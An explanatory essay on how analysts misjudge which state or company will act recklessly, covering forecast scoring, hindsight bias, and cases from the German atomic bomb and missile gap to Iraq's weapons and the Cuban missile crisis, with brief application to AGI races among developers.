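# Mistaken forecasts about which actor would behave recklessly

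## What does it mean to forecast that an actor will be reckless?

A government can fear one rival and trust another, only to be attacked by the one it trusted while the other holds back. Regulators, investors and researchers have the same problem when they judge which bank is hiding losses or which company will skip a safety test. They usually have to act before they can find out whether they are right, and they have often picked the wrong actor.

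Organised work on the problem grew out of military intelligence. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, traced the craft to the late 1940s, when threats such as the Berlin blockade led American analysts to list what a state might do before attacking. North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 still largely surprised them. Within weeks the US government had an interagency Watch Committee, which met weekly for 25 years. Psychologists and political scientists later took up the same questions. People now make such forecasts about companies too, including frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

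### Which acts count

A reckless act is a specified act that imposes serious risk on others and that the actor could have avoided. The actor might escalate, which means moving a conflict to a more dangerous level, for instance by blockading a port or invading. It might defect, which means breaking or exploiting a restraint that others are keeping, as a state does when it secretly builds weapons that it and its neighbours have all renounced. Or it might cut corners on safety, usually to save time or money. The temptation to cut corners is strongest in a race, where a developer works faster and less safely to finish before a rival. In AI, the race is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks. These categories overlap. For example, a company that promises a regulator it will test a product and then sells it untested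 has both defected and cut corners.

The words "could have avoided" exclude accidents. If a chemical plant leaks because a sound, inspected valve breaks, the leak is an accident. But a manager who runs the plant knowing that the valve failed inspection makes a reckless decision, even if the valve holds. Someone who correctly predicted a leak may therefore not have predicted anything about how the manager would behave.

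Forecasts, too, should be judged separately from their results. If an analyst puts the chance of an invasion at 20 per cent and it happens, the analyst has not necessarily blundered, since one in five such forecasts should end that way. A forecast is bad if the evidence available at the time did not support it, whatever happened later. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of how scholars grade warnings, cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that people can be right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones.

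### Forecast against outcome

If forecasts come as a plain yes or no, only four things can happen.

| | The actor does the act | The actor does not do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: it will** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Forecast: it will hold back** | Miss | Correct reassurance |

An observer who misjudges which of two actors will be reckless usually raises a false alarm about one and misses the danger from the other. The observer focuses on the feared rival and has no attention left for the other actor.

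The table is crude, because most forecasters have some probability in mind and somebody must decide how high it has to be to count as "will". Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from one intelligence unit and set the cut-off at 50 per cent. That is a natural choice, but it counts some useful forecasts as misses. Grabo thought that a judgment in early December 1941 of even a 10 per cent chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the United States to disperse its fleet.

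Lowering the threshold for warning that an actor will be reckless turns some misses into correct warnings, but it also turns some correct reassurances into false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. An agency that moves its threshold after each scandal, as Mandel and Barnes fear intelligence services do, may change which error it makes without getting better at distinguishing reckless actors from others.

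### What an actor can do and what it will do

An actor's capabilities are all the things it could do, and its intentions are the things it has decided to do. *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a 1956 article by Abbot Smith in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how analysts get from capabilities to intentions. They begin with everything a country has the power to do that would affect American security. That list is too long to be useful, so they strike out the unlikely items. They may strike out an action because it would serve none of the country's aims, because the country's politics or morals rule it out, or because the consequences would do it too much harm. In Smith's example, Britain was able to conquer Iceland but had no reason to.

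When analysts strike a capability off the list of things an actor might do, they are guessing about the actor's intentions, and this guessing introduces the errors. Smith warned that aims change and often conflict, and that few people would have guessed beforehand that the Yugoslav leader Tito was capable of turning against Stalin. Strict military doctrine forbade analysts to strike out any important capability because it seemed improbable. That rule makes them less likely to overlook a threat, but an analyst who treats every capability as a plan has stopped forecasting, because cautious actors have large armies and large computing budgets too.

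Promises are weak evidence of an actor's intentions. As Yarhi-Milo explains in a 2013 article on how states read their adversaries, actors with good or bad intentions can equally well take an action that requires no sacrifice, so an observer can't use it to tell them apart. A costly signal is an act or commitment that an actor with reckless plans could imitate only by making a large sacrifice. Scrapping half one's missiles is an example, because a state that meant to use them would give up something it needed.

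Arming is harder to interpret than disarming because of the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and prompt it to respond. Grabo describes how this can mislead analysts when one side puts its forces on alert and the other responds. An analyst who knows only about the response reports it as an offensive move, when it may be a defensive one.

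### Keeping score

A forecaster who knows nothing specific about an actor can start with the base rate, which is how often actors of that kind do the act. If one in three companies skips a certain test, the forecaster should start with a one in three chance that any given company will skip it, then adjust that estimate for the company's reputation, track record and any inside information.

To see how the scoring works, suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each promised to run the same safety test before their next release. Three forecasters each give a probability that each company will skip the test. One fears Alder and trusts Cedar, one holds the opposite view, and one knows only the base rate. Alder and Birch then run the test, and Cedar does not.

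| Forecaster | Alder (ran it) | Birch (ran it) | Cedar (skipped it) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears Alder | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.513 |
| Fears Cedar | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.047 |
| Knows only the base rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.222 |

The last column gives the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the act happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts *f* and outcomes *o*, it is (1/N) Σ (*f* − *o*)². A lower score is better. The forecaster who feared Alder has gaps of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, which square to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.81 and average 0.513. The score is named after Brier, a US Weather Bureau meteorologist who described it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950).

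Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but reports *f* expects a score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Exaggerating to sound decisive or hedging to stay safe makes the expected score worse.

The first two forecasters were equally alarmed, with probabilities averaging 0.4 in both rows. Their scores, 0.047 and 0.513, differ only because they suspected different companies. Detailed beliefs about who is dangerous can also make a forecaster less accurate than having no beliefs. The forecaster who feared Alder did much worse than the one who had looked into nothing, and worse than a person who answers 50 per cent to every question, who would score 0.25.

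The forecasters in the first two rows differ in discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to actors that do the act than to those that do not. One way to measure it is to pair each actor that did the act with each that did not, then find the share of pairs in which the actor that did it had the higher probability, counting ties as half. The forecaster who feared Cedar gets both pairs right and scores 1. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the one who feared Alder scores 0. Mandel and Barnes use an equivalent measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

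Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 80 per cent, the event happens about 80 per cent of the time. Three forecasts are too few to test this, so a long scored series, such as the American estimates of which states would seek nuclear weapons, is much better evidence than an anecdote. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. The base-rate forecaster in the table is as well calibrated as anyone could be but cannot tell which company to inspect.

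Brier scores from different settings should be compared with care, because everyone tends to score well when the act is rare. If only 5 actors in 100 commit the act, a person who says "5 per cent" every time scores 0.0475. That is almost the same score as the forecaster who picked out Cedar, even though this person doesn't discriminate between actors at all. Mandel and Barnes deal with this by splitting the Brier score into parts. One part is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, which depends on the setting and not on the forecaster's skill. The others measure discrimination and calibration.

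### Why famous cases mislead

Most people know this subject through disasters, which are a poor sample of forecasts. Official inquiries follow surprise attacks, not quiet years that analysts correctly predicted. Ikani finds the same bias among scholars, who mostly study single failures, partly because successes are less visible and often stay classified. These case studies can show how forecasts go wrong but not how often, because they leave out the forecasts that went right.

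Knowing that a disaster happened also makes it seem more likely in hindsight. Richards Heuer, in a book from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), describes an experiment in which five groups of 20 people read a 150-word account of the struggle between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. One group read only the account, while each of the other four also read a different ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been. People who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent, while those who read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. Across six such experiments, with 547 participants, knowing the ending roughly doubled its apparent probability. It also changed which facts readers thought relevant, and asking them to answer as if they did not know the ending made little difference.

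Recent replications make it less clear how far to trust those numbers. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's original 1975 study, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. The doubling is probably not reliable. But even without hindsight bias, investigators would overestimate how predictable an event was, because, as Grabo points out, they can read material that nobody had received, translated or had time to consider before it happened. Heuer suggests a check that works against both problems, which is to ask whether the same evidence would have made the opposite outcome look predictable too.

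A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. If a state learns that its plan has leaked, or finds the defenders ready, it may call off the attack, and the analyst's correct warning is then recorded as a false alarm. In the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. According to Grabo, several warnings of the attack were valid when issued, but the postponements made them look false, and the French and the Dutch became so sceptical that they failed to alert their forces for the real attack on 10 May 1940. An adversary can also cause false alarms on purpose. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models an attacker who delays to ruin the credibility of the expert giving the warnings.

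A forecast can also help cause the recklessness it predicts. Mobilising in response to a warning may frighten a rival into striking first, which makes the forecast look impressive. No scoring rule fully corrects for this, but it helps to record how people responded to a forecast and to ask for the probability on a stated assumption, such as "if nobody reinforces the border".

### Naming the act in advance

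It is very often an actor's rivals who call it reckless. A state that mobilises calls the move prudent, and a company that ships early says the test it skipped was redundant. A forecast that an actor "will behave recklessly" lets the forecaster decide what counts as reckless after seeing what the actor did, and a forecaster who already distrusts the actor will find something that qualifies.

Professionals make a milder version of this mistake. Mandel and Barnes found that about 20 per cent of the numerical forecasts they examined had ambiguous outcomes, typically because nobody had defined the event precisely enough. Roughly another 16 per cent of forecasts used words like "could" and "might" instead of a number. Nor can people rely on memory to recover what they predicted. In another experiment that Heuer recounts, 119 people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's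 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. When asked three to six months later what they had said, 84 per cent remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

A forecast of recklessness can be tested fairly only if the actor, the act, the deadline and the probability are written down beforehand. "Cedar can't be trusted on safety" names only the actor. A testable forecast would be "There is a 30 per cent chance that Cedar will release its next model before 31 December without publishing the test results it promised", which Cedar's friends and enemies would have to score the same way. A forecast this specific can miss other reckless acts, since Cedar may publish the results on time and do something worse that nobody had thought to name.

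## When did analysts fear the wrong state?

The best-documented false alarms about states concern weapons, because people can eventually count them. Four of these alarms shaped American policy between 1939 and 2003. They concerned Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, Mao's China and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The people who feared these governments were right to think them hostile, but misjudged whether each would do a particular dangerous thing by a certain time.

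### The German atomic bomb

In the winter of 1938–39 two Berlin chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered with the help of the exiled physicist Lise Meitner that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists soon saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb, and those who had fled Hitler worried that he would get one first. Einstein (1939) wrote to President Roosevelt on 2 August, at the urging of the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. His evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments.

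American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in the middle of 1942. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes a memo from that June by Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago. Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no access to intelligence on Germany and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew and had started earlier. The warning also helped his case for speeding up his programme, though Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine.

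Germany was by then moving away from building a bomb. Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, had run a small uranium project since the start of the war. The historian Mark Walker explains in an article for the Deutsches Museum that, after the invasion of Russia stalled in late 1941, the office decided the research could not affect the outcome of the war and passed the project to a civilian agency. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told a military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb, and according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Germany then abandoned the idea. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, continued to support uranium research but spent far more on the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks, compared with about 10 million for the uranium project.

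Historians still disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker thinks the German and American projects were comparable until the summer of 1942, and that the Germans did what they could with what they had. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, reply that Germany never started a bomb programme, so one could not have failed. They point out that no German physicist worked out how a bomb would function, whereas the émigrés Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did so in Birmingham within a few days in 1940. Army Ordnance's report of February 1942 praised plutonium as an explosive in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical chapters recorded no work on it. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a crash programme by about the middle of 1940, though success was unlikely even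 then.

Fear of a German atomic bomb led to the Manhattan Project, which cost 2 billion dollars. It also led the Allies to send three commando raids and 140 bombers against the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for reactors. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project. None of this scared Germany into holding back, since German intelligence apparently had no idea how large the American effort was. The alarm was therefore false, unlike warnings that only look false because the enemy noticed them and called off its plan.

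The evidence against a German bomb built up slowly. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the scientists a bomb project would have needed most. Peierls and a colleague surveyed six months of this literature for the British in August 1942 and found little to alarm them. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Paul Rosbaud, a British spy, is claimed to have reported the German decision during the war, but the documentation is thin, according to *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference abstract.

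General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was harder to convince. He told the British in January 1944 that he could not accept their conclusion while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. Joshua Rovner, reviewing a history of American atomic espionage in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable*, describes how Groves and others turned contrary evidence into support. They reasoned that if German physicists were publishing freely, the regime must be trying to look lax, and that if there was no trace of a project, its security must be excellent, so nothing Germany did could count against their view.

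The Allies had to invade Europe to find out whether Germany had an atomic bomb. A team of scientists and soldiers called the Alsos mission followed the Allied armies, and in November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from documents in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, when the mission had captured the German scientists and their uranium.

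One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because of this news. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that he had joined to stop a Nazi victory and no longer had a reason to be there once it was evident, late in 1944, that Germany had given up its bomb project. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of spying, conceded that it was worthless, and still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Among colleagues who had shared his motive, many told him they were staying to see whether the theory worked, others because they hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

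The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1942. Wellerstein thinks so, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a 2022 article that warns against such scares, American scientists were "surely right" to push for a bomb that year given what they knew. By the end of 1943 the evidence no longer supported a high probability of a German bomb, though it may still have justified caution. Rovner argues that a false alarm did little harm in a war that the Allies already meant to fight until the Nazi regime fell, while a miss could have been catastrophic. That is true of the war against Germany, but the American bomb remained after Germany's defeat, and the harm from the false alarm should include some share of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the nuclear arms race that followed.

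### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American intelligence analysts feared the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and between 1954 and 1957 they predicted that it would have hundreds of long-range bombers. The Soviets encouraged this belief at an air show in 1955 by flying the same few aircraft past the spectators more than once. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay on mistaken arms races, reports that the Soviets had only 30 of the new M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. The M-4 also lacked the range to attack the United States and fly home. American U-2 spy planes, which began crossing Soviet territory in July 1956, helped expose the error.

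Belfield connects this "bomber gap" with the growth of the American fleet to more than 2,500 bombers. The connection is weaker than it appears, because much of that fleet consisted of medium-range B-47s that the United States had ordered in bulk during the Korean War, before the scare.

The "missile gap" was a bigger scare. In August 1957 the Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America in about half an hour. In October they launched Sputnik, the first satellite, while American missile tests were failing. In November a panel advising President Eisenhower warned in the Gaither Report that the Soviets were pulling ahead. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, later recalled that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs "almost certainly by 1960-61"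 and thousands later in the decade. With several hundred, the Soviets could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and then attacked or blackmailed the country at will. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to draw on it.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to keep the fear alive by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", but he was bluffing. In September 1961, American intelligence used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. According to Ellsberg's memoir, exactly four had been found, all at one site, while the United States had about forty ICBMs. The Soviets could have built many more in the three years after their first test but had chosen not to. This shocked Ellsberg most, because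 it undermined the belief that they were bent on conquest as Hitler had been.

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter, a leading RAND strategist, noted that American officials had also badly underestimated how many shorter-range missiles the Soviets would aim at Europe. By 1963 that error roughly cancelled out the overestimate of ICBMs. Wohlstetter attributed the underestimate to ethnocentrism, since Americans had assumed that the Soviets cared most about America.

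Belfield suggests that belief in the missile gap brought the building and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. That is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's decision in 1955 to make the ICBM a top national priority. There is clearer evidence that correcting the mistake had little effect, since the United States knew by the end of 1961 that the Soviet Union was not ahead and still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

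Belfield also thinks Washington did damage by the way it revealed the truth. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced in a speech that America was far ahead, which humiliated Khrushchev in the middle of a party congress and may have fed the tensions that led to the Cuban missile crisis. The largest nuclear test in history took place nine days later. Khrushchev had already announced it on 17 October, so it cannot have originated as a response to the speech, although Belfield counts it as an immediate one.

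In 1957 and 1958 it was reasonable to worry about a missile gap, because the Soviets had a working missile and a closed country to hide it in. But the evidence did not justify the words "almost certainly". Analysts knew roughly what Soviet factories could produce and assumed Soviet leaders had decided to produce that much, although the American army and navy dissented at the time.

### Checking that there is a race

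Belfield uses the German bomb and the missile gap to warn people who worry about AI. In both cases, he argues, brilliant and well-meaning people believed that a totalitarian enemy was sprinting towards a terrible weapon, and they urged their own government to sprint too. By a sprint he means a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year. The enemy was not sprinting, so the main effect of their urging was to bring the weapon into the world sooner. He fears a repeat with AGI, most likely an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. People might believe that a rival had more than a 10 per cent chance of building AGI first, and demand a sprint before anyone had solved the safety problems.

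He advises being highly confident that a rival sprint is under way before joining or calling for a sprint. He suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, large concentrations of computing hardware and unusual government spending. He also tells experts to be wary of secrecy, which kept Rotblat's reasons from his colleagues and the 1961 missile estimate from the public.

Belfield's account of the German decision needs correcting. He says Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942, partly because Heisenberg could not rule out a nuclear explosion setting fire to the atmosphere. The story about the atmosphere comes from Speer's memoirs. Walker says Army Ordnance made the key decision the previous winter, while Popp and colleagues think Germany had lost any real chance of a bomb by about the middle of 1940. Neither account includes a decision by Hitler against a bomb. This makes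 Belfield's advice harder to follow. A spy might have stolen the record of a decision by Hitler, but if Popp and colleagues are right, nobody began a bomb programme and there was no such decision to record. Groves had run into the same difficulty, because reports that nobody could see a bomb project did not prove there wasn't one.

In the comments, a reader named Christian thought the essay suffered from hindsight, because the scientists of 1939 did not know what Germany would do and had to weigh the chance that a murderous regime would get the bomb first. Belfield agreed that what people did between 1939 and 1942, and again around 1957 to 1959, was defensible. He added that better information would have been very valuable, and that the build-up continued even after the truth came out. But his concession is hard to reconcile with his rule. Nobody in 1942 could have been highly confident about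 the German programme, so scientists who followed the rule would have held back when he agrees they were arguably right to go ahead.

Another reader, Stefan, objected that two chosen cases cannot show a general tendency to overestimate rivals. Belfield's essay also mentions an underestimate: American officials thought the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they needed four years. Belfield accepted Stefan's objection. He wrote that he had not defined the full set of cases or shown that his two were typical, and that he had relied mostly on two books. He had meant to offer a cautionary tale that might prompt someone to ask whether a race was real, and he hoped somebody would count the cases. That is a fair defence, but it means readers cannot use the essay to judge how likely a feared race is to be an illusion.

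A third reader, Pablo, drew a different lesson from Rotblat's departure. Other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information and stayed, which suggests that people who have invested in a race find it hard to leave even after learning that their rival has dropped out. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. This seems to me better supported than the essay's main claim, since both projects continued after their original reason had gone.

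Wohlstetter had already done some of the counting that Belfield hoped for. He compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet forces that American defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviets had deployed by the predicted date. Each prediction gave a high and a low figure.

| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Midpoint above the actual number | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
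|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

After their forecasts of Soviet missile numbers proved too high, American officials spent a decade forecasting too few. Even the high figure in their forecasts reached the actual number only 9 times in 51. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, saw no sign that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's, but by the early 1970s they had more missiles.

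Wohlstetter's figures begin just after the missile gap closed, so they leave out the most famous overestimate. Several of the 51 predictions cover the same forces, so together they are weaker evidence than 51 separate tests would be. He was also arguing against people who believed that exaggerated fears drove the arms race. Still, the same government overestimated the same rival for a few years and then underestimated it for about ten, which is difficult to explain as a standing habit of exaggeration.

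### China's first bomb

President Kennedy feared China more than he feared the Soviet Union. He told reporters in August 1963 that a nuclear-armed China could by the 1970s become more dangerous than anything the world had faced since 1945, because it had a Stalinist government set on war and weak countries all around it. He said the Russians had usually been cautious.

He had reasons for thinking so. China had fought American troops in Korea, shelled islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and gone to war with India in 1962. Mao's remarks about how much of humanity would survive a nuclear war had horrified even his Soviet allies.

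The United States considered stopping China's nuclear programme by force. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. American planners also looked at air strikes, sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan. By September 1964, with a test clearly approaching, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test than launch an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. An American intelligence estimate in August had judged that the test would probably not come before the end of the year. The government also overestimated how dangerous China would be with a bomb.

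China then showed restraint for decades. On the day of the test it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make and deserved little weight, but the small size of China's arsenal was better evidence of restraint. In 1967 McNamara justified an anti-missile system partly by predicting that China would have its first ICBMs in the early 1970s and a modest force by the middle of the decade. China did not deploy a missile that could reach the whole United States until 1981, and in the 1990s it had only about 20 of them. As late as 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s, when the United States and Russia each had thousands of warheads.

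China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, which was arguably more reckless than anything it did with its own arsenal. But Kennedy's forecast was about war and intimidation, and it was wrong.

In 1963 and 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made a calmer forecast. He argued that a small Chinese arsenal would hardly change the balance of power and that China's leaders would probably use it to deter attack. He also doubted that air strikes would work for long, since the United States might not know where all the plants were and China could rebuild. He had the same evidence as Kennedy but gave more weight to how China had behaved when it risked war with a stronger power, and less to what Mao said.

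The arsenal has since grown quickly. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China to at least double its stockpile over the following decade, and China did so in about three years. In 2021 researchers studying satellite pictures found hundreds of new missile silos in China's western deserts. The Pentagon now puts the stockpile at over 600 warheads and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. This growth does not vindicate Kennedy's 1963 forecast, because he was talking about the 1970s, and a warning that may take sixty years to come true doesn't help a government decide when to act. More recently, analysts who had grown used to a small Chinese force made the opposite mistake and underestimated how fast it would expand.

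### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. They judged that Iraq, if left alone, would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. Keeping or building such weapons would break the promise Iraq had made to give them all up after losing the Gulf War in 1991. The agencies wrote the estimate in less than three weeks, at the request of senators who were about to vote on war.

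Iraq's record was bad. It had gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that its nuclear programme was much more advanced than anyone had thought. In 1995, the defection of Saddam's son-in-law forced Iraq to admit more about its large biological weapons programme. From the end of 1998, there were no inspectors in the country.

The newer evidence was much weaker. The agencies relied on an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, for their claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, although no American intelligence officer had questioned him before the estimate came out. They took a shipment of aluminium tubes as a sign of uranium enrichment, but experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq had restarted a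 nuclear programme. The agencies included these dissents in the estimate but barely softened its main conclusions.

The agencies were more cautious about what Saddam would do with such weapons. In a letter to the Senate that month, the CIA judged that he was unlikely to attack the United States with them for now, but more likely to if he thought an American invasion was coming. A case for preventive war needed a forecast of his intentions as well as his capabilities, and the government's own analysts were fairly reassuring about his intentions.

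The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The war killed about 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country after the invasion and found no weapons stockpiles. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by 1996. Saddam had wanted to be able to start again once sanctions ended. He had also been slow to dispel the suspicion that he was armed, partly because he wanted Iran to believe it.

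The sanctions and inspections of the 1990s had largely worked, but the analysts had not noticed. They took every gap in Iraq's paperwork as a sign of concealment, much as Groves had taken the lack of news from Germany. Groves's suspicion added little to a war already under way, whereas Rovner uses Iraq as an example of a false alarm that encourages war against a state that poses no real threat.

In the autumn of 2002 it was reasonable to think that Iraq probably had some chemical or biological weapons, and even governments that opposed the war, including France and Germany, suspected it. But near certainty was not justified, and the nuclear claim was weak from the start. The case for the forecast then got worse. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited about 500 sites, including some that American intelligence had recommended, without finding any stockpile. On 7 March 2003, thirteen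 days before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

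## When did analysts trust the wrong state?

In September 1962, American analysts failed to foresee that Khrushchev would put missiles in Cuba, a year after learning that they had badly overestimated the Soviet missile force. The analysts who misjudged the Soviet Union in 1962, Egypt in 1973 and Russia in 2022 mostly knew that these governments were hostile, but trusted them to be careful.

### Missiles in Cuba

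Soviet ships began delivering far more arms to Cuba in the last week of July 1962. Fidel Castro's communist government had defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before and feared another. On 29 August an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for anti-aircraft missiles. President Kennedy needed to know whether the Soviets would add missiles that could hit American cities.

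In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (19 September 1962), the intelligence agencies thought the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Castro and understood that an offensive base might provoke the attack they hoped to deter. The agencies conceded that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base more likely and judged either one "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

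Soviet crews were already building missile sites in western Cuba. According to a timetable in the CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*, a collection of documents from 1962, work on sites for intermediate-range missiles had begun at Guanajay by early September, and work on the first sites for medium-range missiles began near San Cristóbal between 15 and 20 September. A U-2 photographed the San Cristóbal sites on 14 October. Two weeks later, after the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

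John McCone, the CIA's director, had been warning of missiles since 10 August. On 23 August he told Kennedy that he could not see why the Soviets would build such an expensive air defence unless they wanted to stop American planes from seeing something else. He kept arguing by cable from his honeymoon in France. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, his deputy replied on 11 September that the Board of National Estimates, the CIA's senior panel of analysts, still found other explanations more reasonable. *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31* records his objection to the finished estimate. He wrote that a base in Cuba would strengthen the Soviets' position in every other dispute, so they "might take an unexpected risk" to get one.

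McCone's colleagues had some reason to doubt him. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, points out that the Soviets had already given the same anti-aircraft missile to other friendly states. Kennedy's advisers also distrusted McCone because he was a fiercely anti-communist Republican businessman with almost no experience of intelligence. That August he suggested faking an attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Someone so eager for a confrontation might have predicted missiles whatever the evidence, so one correct prediction is weak evidence of good judgment.

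Senator Kenneth Keating told the Senate on 31 August that Soviet troops in Cuba were probably working on or near a missile base. The Wilson Center's *Senator Keating's Source* traces his claim to West German intelligence. But work on the San Cristóbal missile site began two weeks after he spoke. His informants may have seen one of the anti-aircraft sites that Soviet crews were already building across western Cuba.

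In *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, the CIA later ranked the September estimate among the "greatest estimative blunders" of American intelligence. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). Observers in Cuba had sent in more than a thousand pieces of information over six months, of which the CIA's inspector general found eight that could be linked to offensive missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these should have made an analyst stop, but none had arrived by 19 September, and U-2 photographs had repeatedly proved such reports wrong. Without direct evidence, the board looked at earlier crises and found that the Soviets had been cautious. Kent also rejected always predicting the worst, because policymakers would either stop listening or become frightened and do something foolish.

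Kent's main argument was that Khrushchev, not the board, had misjudged. The board had correctly expected that the United States would not tolerate missiles in Cuba, as Khrushchev found out in October. Kent wrote that the analysts missed Khrushchev's decision to put them there because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

That defends the board's reading of Washington, but its job was to forecast what Moscow would do, and leaders make mistakes often enough that forecasters should allow for them. Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, adds that nobody seems to have checked the assumption that Moscow understood how Americans felt about Castro. He also notes that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, not weak. Khrushchev expected that the Americans would not dare to invade Cuba once the missiles were ready to fire. The board had considered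 that missiles might provoke an attack, but not that the Soviets might install them to prevent one.

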